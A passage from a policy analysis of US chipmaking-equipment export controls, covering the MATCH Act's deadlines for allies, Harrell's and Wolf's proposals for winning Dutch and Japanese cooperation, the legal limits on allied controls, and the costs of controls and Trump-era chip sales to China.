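- **90 days:** they brief Congress on the talks with allies and on possible incentives.
- **150 days:** Commerce tightens the controls on American equipment, and the two departments certify either that each ally has matched them or that diplomacy has failed.
- **240 days:** the latest date for that certification, if the departments use a single waiver of up to 90 days for an ally that is taking concrete steps.

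If diplomacy fails, Commerce must apply the American controls to the ally's equipment. The bill would make this easy by setting the de minimis threshold at zero. It would also cover foreign machines containing chips "presumptively" made with US technology, so officials would not have to trace where each chip came from. Commerce could also restrict how foreign toolmakers use essential components, which might be simpler than claiming authority over the whole machine.

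The bill names all DUV immersion machines, so the Dutch machine in the earlier example would need an American licence, which officials would normally refuse. It also names equipment for etching at very low temperatures, where Tokyo Electron competes with Lam Research. The country-wide ban would not apply to existing foreign-owned plants in China. Servicing the listed Chinese companies' plants would also need a licence, giving Commerce power over foreign engineers that it now largely lacks.

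Unlike Harrell's proposal, the bill covers partly aligned countries. To be certified, an ally would need both to control exports of the equipment to all of China and to refuse sales to the listed plants. Commerce could lift the American controls once the ally's own controls had the same practical effect, and would have to restore them if the ally later weakened its rules.

The sponsors argue that a deadline would strengthen American diplomacy. The Office of Senator Ricketts (2026) says stricter US controls have let allied companies take sales from American ones, and the Office of Senator Kim says looser rules for foreign suppliers undermine the purpose of the US controls. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues on security grounds that allied firms can still sell China older lithography machines capable of producing AI chips and maintain those already installed there.

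The Dutch government rejected the MATCH Act in November 2026, citing sovereignty and the economic risk to ASML, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reported that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales could be at risk. The bill would let the Dutch government keep issuing the licences, but only if it made the same decisions as the US government, so the sovereignty objection has some merit.

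The Next Web reports that the bill would require Japan to expand its controls on 23 types of equipment, but the Japanese government does not appear to have responded publicly. China's government has promised "necessary measures" to protect its companies but has not announced any new retaliation.

The timetable looks short even for a willing ally. Japan and the Netherlands each took more than nine months to follow the American controls of October 2022, which is longer than the bill would allow even with the full waiver. Harrell estimates that changes to allies' laws could take a couple of years. The bill meets his condition that Washington should talk to its allies, but it probably gives them too little time to do more than extend the powers they already have.

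The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version of the bill on 22 April 2026, according to TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review*. By July, lawmakers were trying to add three export control measures to the annual defence authorisation bill. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported China's objections to the move.

On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding three chip bills to the defence package. His was the last approval needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The main bill would stop Nvidia from selling its Blackwell-class AI chips to China for at least 18 months.

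The MATCH Act is probably another of the three. Senator Jim Banks said that Ricketts had export control legislation "baked into that bill as well", according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026), but Banks did not name it, and Ricketts has sponsored other chip bills. As of 7 December, the Senate had not passed the package, and its final text may differ from the April version on the deadline or the equipment covered.

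## How would Harrell win allied consent, and what does he think controls cost?

Harrell wants Washington to win allies over with a senior envoy, an agreed list of technologies to control, and a public case in allied countries about what China is doing. He accepts that controls cost American companies money, but thinks the cost is easy to overstate, especially compared with the cost of a war over Taiwan. He set out these views in May 2024, before the second Trump administration put tariffs on allies and agreed to let Nvidia sell better chips to China.

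### An envoy and a public case

Harrell endorsed Kevin Wolf's proposal for an export control envoy, both in writing and at the hearing. Wolf (2024), in *Testimony before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, proposed an ambassador-at-large or special envoy who would report to the White House and work only on export controls with allies. The envoy would visit each country, listen to its government's concerns, explain the security case for each control and work out matching rules.

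Harrell told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that he supported this because someone has to keep allies' attention on high-profile problems such as Huawei. He said someone also has to spend years working with ministers and legislatures to bring very different allied legal systems closer to the American one.

He also thinks talks between governments are not enough in countries such as Germany and Italy, where companies have a lot to lose and the public hears little about the drawbacks of trade with China. A minister who restricted trade would upset those companies and gain little support from voters. Harrell would try to change this by showing the public evidence of China's military modernisation and human rights abuses. He says the abuses resonate strongly in many allied countries.

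Wolf's experience abroad suggests that allies need a lot of persuading. Most people he met at conferences saw no security reason for the new controls. As some put it, "North Korea is a threat. China is a market." He usually made some progress by explaining that chipmaking tools produce the chips used in supercomputers, which help design missiles.

An envoy would now have more evidence to offer allies. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, describes a Georgetown study of thousands of Chinese military procurement documents. They include requests for AI to identify targets, coordinate drone swarms and support commanders' decisions. They also include requests for the chips to run it, which are often American designs.

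But the most important Dutch concession, the 2019 limits on EUV machines, did not need a public campaign. The first Trump administration reportedly won it by showing Dutch leaders classified intelligence, according to CSIS. Germany also acted without waiting for public support. In July 2024, two months after Harrell testified, it added wafer inspection and dry etching equipment to its national control list, and officials told CSIS they did so to align with the United States.

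The Netherlands and Japan have often restricted their toolmakers discreetly to limit Chinese retaliation, according to CSIS's 2026 commentary *New Momentum, Old Problems*. A public American campaign could make such discretion harder. Harrell's public case seems more useful for changes that need a parliament's vote than for licensing decisions that ministers can make themselves.

### A shared list of technologies

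Harrell broadly accepts the Biden administration's formula of a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies. But he says Americans still have to agree among themselves, and with their allies, on which technologies to include. He would start from the White House science office's list of critical and emerging technologies. The February 2024 version has 18 entries, including AI, semiconductors, robotics and advanced materials. Officials would work with allies to find chokepoints in each field, decide where controls would help, and update their priorities whenever the list changed.

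A shared list could reassure allies who have watched the chip rules widen several times and wonder where they will stop. But the list's eighteen broad fields already cover a lot, and Harrell would add older defence industries such as aerospace. The list also reflects a consensus within the US executive branch that other governments had no part in reaching.

Allies have found it easier to agree on specific products. Wolf reports that by spring 2024, Britain, France and Spain had each adopted controls on certain items for quantum computing, chipmaking and the 3D printing of metal parts. The Wassenaar Arrangement would probably have listed these items if Russia and other members had not blocked them.

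### What allied law allows

Washington can control listed items, sales to named organisations (end users), sales of unlisted goods for particular purposes (end uses), and services. Dutch and Japanese law gives those governments broad power only over items. The table draws on CSIS's March 2025 survey.

| Control on | United States | Netherlands, under EU law | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | Can add items alone, and for China only | Can add items alone for public security or human rights | Can add items alone to protect international peace and security |
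| End users | Entity List | No list; the EU has to use sanctions | List of organisations with possible links to weapons of mass destruction |
| End uses | Include advanced chipmaking in China | Weapons of mass destruction, some military uses and cyber-surveillance | Mainly weapons of mass destruction |
| Services | Include help with advanced chipmaking in China | Weapons of mass destruction and some military uses | Weapons of mass destruction |

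The Dutch government can require a licence for an ASML scanner and its spare parts, because both are goods, but it has no general power to stop an ASML engineer from flying to Shanghai to repair a scanner at a SMIC plant. It also cannot use export controls to ban sales to SMIC by name. The EU would have to sanction the company, which requires every member state to agree. Because so much of the relevant law is European, Harrell's envoy would probably have to work in Brussels as well as The Hague.

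The obstacle is only partly legal. The American ban on servicing rests on BIS's novel claim that helping China make advanced chips could amount to supporting weapons of mass destruction. Allied governments already have powers over services connected with such weapons, but they don't interpret those powers that broadly.

In 2023, the Netherlands and Japan both used existing laws to control items outside the Wassenaar list, so the 2026 CSIS commentary goes too far when it says that neither country can do this.

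In the year after Harrell testified, allies mostly added items to their control lists. Alongside the new Dutch controls, Japan announced plans in January 2025 to add 21 items. It also added 42 organisations to its end-user list that month, and officials told CSIS they planned another list for military end users. The planned list would be closer to the American Entity List, but it would include a chipmaker only if officials saw a risk of military use. As of March 2025, no ally had publicly put end-user controls on Chinese chip or AI companies.

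### Rewards for allies

Wolf would also offer allies something in return for matching controls. He listed 16 possible "sweeteners", though he called this the least developed part of his testimony and thought most of them were probably bad ideas for other reasons. Three of them show the range:

- **Easier access to American technology.** The United States has dropped most licence requirements on dual-use goods for Australia and Britain, its partners in the AUKUS defence pact, which are making their export control systems comparable to its own. Other close allies could earn similar treatment.
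- **A seat in the G7.** Countries that adopted the controls would go to the front of the queue. Wolf expected the Netherlands, South Korea and Australia to be interested.
- **Secure supplies of minerals.** Washington would guarantee access to critical minerals and might help build stockpiles in case China cut off exports.

Wolf thinks allies must first believe that the controls serve their own security, but that rewards could help their leaders at home, since China can retaliate against allies more easily than against the United States. Harrell proposes no comparable rewards in his testimony.

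Persuasion, or at least something well short of Wolf's full list, was enough to win the controls of 2019 and 2023. Further controls would be harder to win. ASML earned 27 percent of its revenue in China in 2025, according to CSIS, and about half of Japan's sales of chipmaking equipment went there in the first three quarters of 2024. A minister who accepts the security argument would still have to defend the lost sales, and a G7 seat would not help ASML's workers.

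Protection against retaliation looks more useful. In *The Nexperia Crisis Shows Why Export Controls Need Allied Coordination*, Tan (2026) describes the case of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of basic chips in the Netherlands. In September 2025, Washington extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, which included Nexperia. The Dutch government took control of the company, China blocked exports of its chips, and Volkswagen and Volvo warned that factories might close.

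China could respond to new controls on ASML in the same way, by hurting an industry unrelated to chipmaking tools. Tan suggests that allies promise to retaliate together and invest jointly in other sources of supply. An envoy who could offer something like that would have a much better chance of winning allied consent than with a good argument alone.

### Harrell's account of the costs

Harrell describes two direct costs to American companies, apart from the risk that foreign companies will stop designing products with American parts. Money spent on compliance can't go to research, investment or shareholders, and a company that loses a market won't build an American factory to serve it. By his reasoning, the lost research may matter most, because he considers American and allied innovation more important than export controls for staying ahead of China.

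Harrell argues that the potential loss is smaller than the whole Chinese market. He cites the Semiconductor Industry Association's estimate that about 29 percent of the world's chip sales are in China. But many of those chips go into electronics that China assembles for export. If the assembly moves to another country, chip companies can sell the same chips there, and he expects China's share to fall as supply chains diversify. The controls also cover only advanced chips, so they don't put most of the 29 percent at risk.

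His argument is weaker for chipmaking machines, which stay in Chinese factories and help China build its own industry. Some demand for the machines would move elsewhere if China made fewer chips, but probably not the part driven by Beijing's pursuit of self-sufficiency. Defense Daily's *Trump's Unique Opportunity to Reset Export Control Policy on Semiconductors* is more pessimistic about the overall costs, citing an estimate of $130 billion in lost market value for American businesses. That figure reflects the losses investors expected, which may differ a good deal from the companies' actual losses.

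Harrell mainly argues that failing to impose controls can be expensive too. He cites reports by Bloomberg and the Atlantic Council that a war over Taiwan would cost the world economy trillions of dollars; Bloomberg estimated $10 trillion. But this supports his case only if controls make war less likely, and he doubts that threatening them would. The threat of sanctions did not stop Putin from invading Ukraine, and he fears that Xi Jinping might also decide that a war was worth the sanctions.

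The two views are compatible because Harrell distinguishes threatening controls in a crisis from imposing them beforehand. He thinks the best deterrent is Beijing's fear that it would not win, and that controls imposed now can preserve that fear by slowing China's military development.

Even a small reduction in the risk of war would be worth a lot. If a control cost $10 billion a year (an invented figure) and a war would cost $10 trillion, the control would pay for itself by cutting the yearly chance of war by a tenth of a percentage point. But Harrell does not estimate how much any control reduces the risk. Some controls might increase it, by leaving China with less to lose from a war that shut Taiwan's chip factories.

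The Russian evidence he cites suggests that controls can weaken a military supplier without crippling it. In late 2023, Russia's imports of critical components were about 29 percent below pre-war levels, and its imports of battlefield goods were about 10 percent below. A large coalition imposed those controls. If allies replace whatever American companies stop selling, China's military loses little and the American companies still lose the sales. The war comparison is therefore a better argument for winning allied consent than for going without it.

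Harrell wants the government to measure costs more carefully. He asked the Commission to recommend that Congress create an economic analysis unit at BIS, modelled on the chief economist's office that the Treasury's sanctions agency set up in 2023. Wolf proposed a similar office with broader duties, including checking whether China could get a controlled item from another country. That seems the better design, because a forecast of lost American sales is little help in judging whether a control works. Wolf said BIS lacked the resources to evaluate most of its controls properly.

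### Tariffs and chip sales since 2025

In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licences. Harrell criticised the deal in an NPR interview, *A look at the deal to allow Nvidia chip sales to China* (WUGA, 2025). He said officials had previously judged licences by their effect on national security and American industry, but would now have a financial reason to approve them.

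Harrell agreed with President Trump that the chips were two or three years out of date, but said they were still better than anything China could make. The payment did not reduce the security risk. He suggested selling only older chips, or carefully restricting who could use them. He also thought the deal might be illegal, because a 2018 law appears to forbid fees for export licences, though companies that had just agreed to pay were unlikely to sue.

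Trump then expanded the policy in December 2025, announcing that Nvidia could sell China its more powerful H200 chip for a 25 percent charge, which he formally imposed in January 2026, Lawfare reports. China had not approved imports of the H200 by June, according to Bresnick.

Harrell did not discuss allies in the NPR interview, but other analysts soon did. Janet Egan, a former Australian official, pointed out that Washington had asked allies to accept losses for their own companies and was now taking a share of sales to China. She was discussing the August deal on the *Scaling Laws* podcast, where Harrell was also a guest (Rozenshtein, Egan and colleagues, 2025). Tan makes a stronger version of this argument about the H200, whose production depends on ASML's EUV machines. The Dutch have refused to sell those machines to China, at considerable cost to themselves.

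The sales would also undermine Harrell's public case, because an envoy who told Dutch voters that advanced chips strengthen China's military would have to explain why the United States sells them. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) adds that frequent changes in US policy make it hard for the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan to plan. Emily Kilcrease, a Washington analyst, noted in Export Compliance Daily's *Allies Viewed as Less Willing to Derisk From China* (2025) that the United States had traditionally refused to bargain over national security controls but was becoming more willing to.

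Harrell does not appear to have said publicly how Trump's tariffs affect allies' willingness to match chip controls. The 2026 CSIS commentary argues that tariffs and threats against a NATO ally have made closer cooperation harder to defend politically in allied countries. The Defense Daily article instead describes an opportunity, because Trump has shown that he will use tariffs and defence protection to pressure allies to comply.

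Pressure can get results. Tan cites court documents suggesting that the threat of US restrictions influenced the Dutch action against Nexperia. But the Dutch later gave up control of the company, after China had shown that it could hurt European carmakers. Persuasion would also be hard to resume. CSIS reports that BIS has lost many experienced negotiators and sharply reduced its staff's contact with foreign governments, so an envoy appointed now would have far less expert support than Harrell could have expected in 2024.
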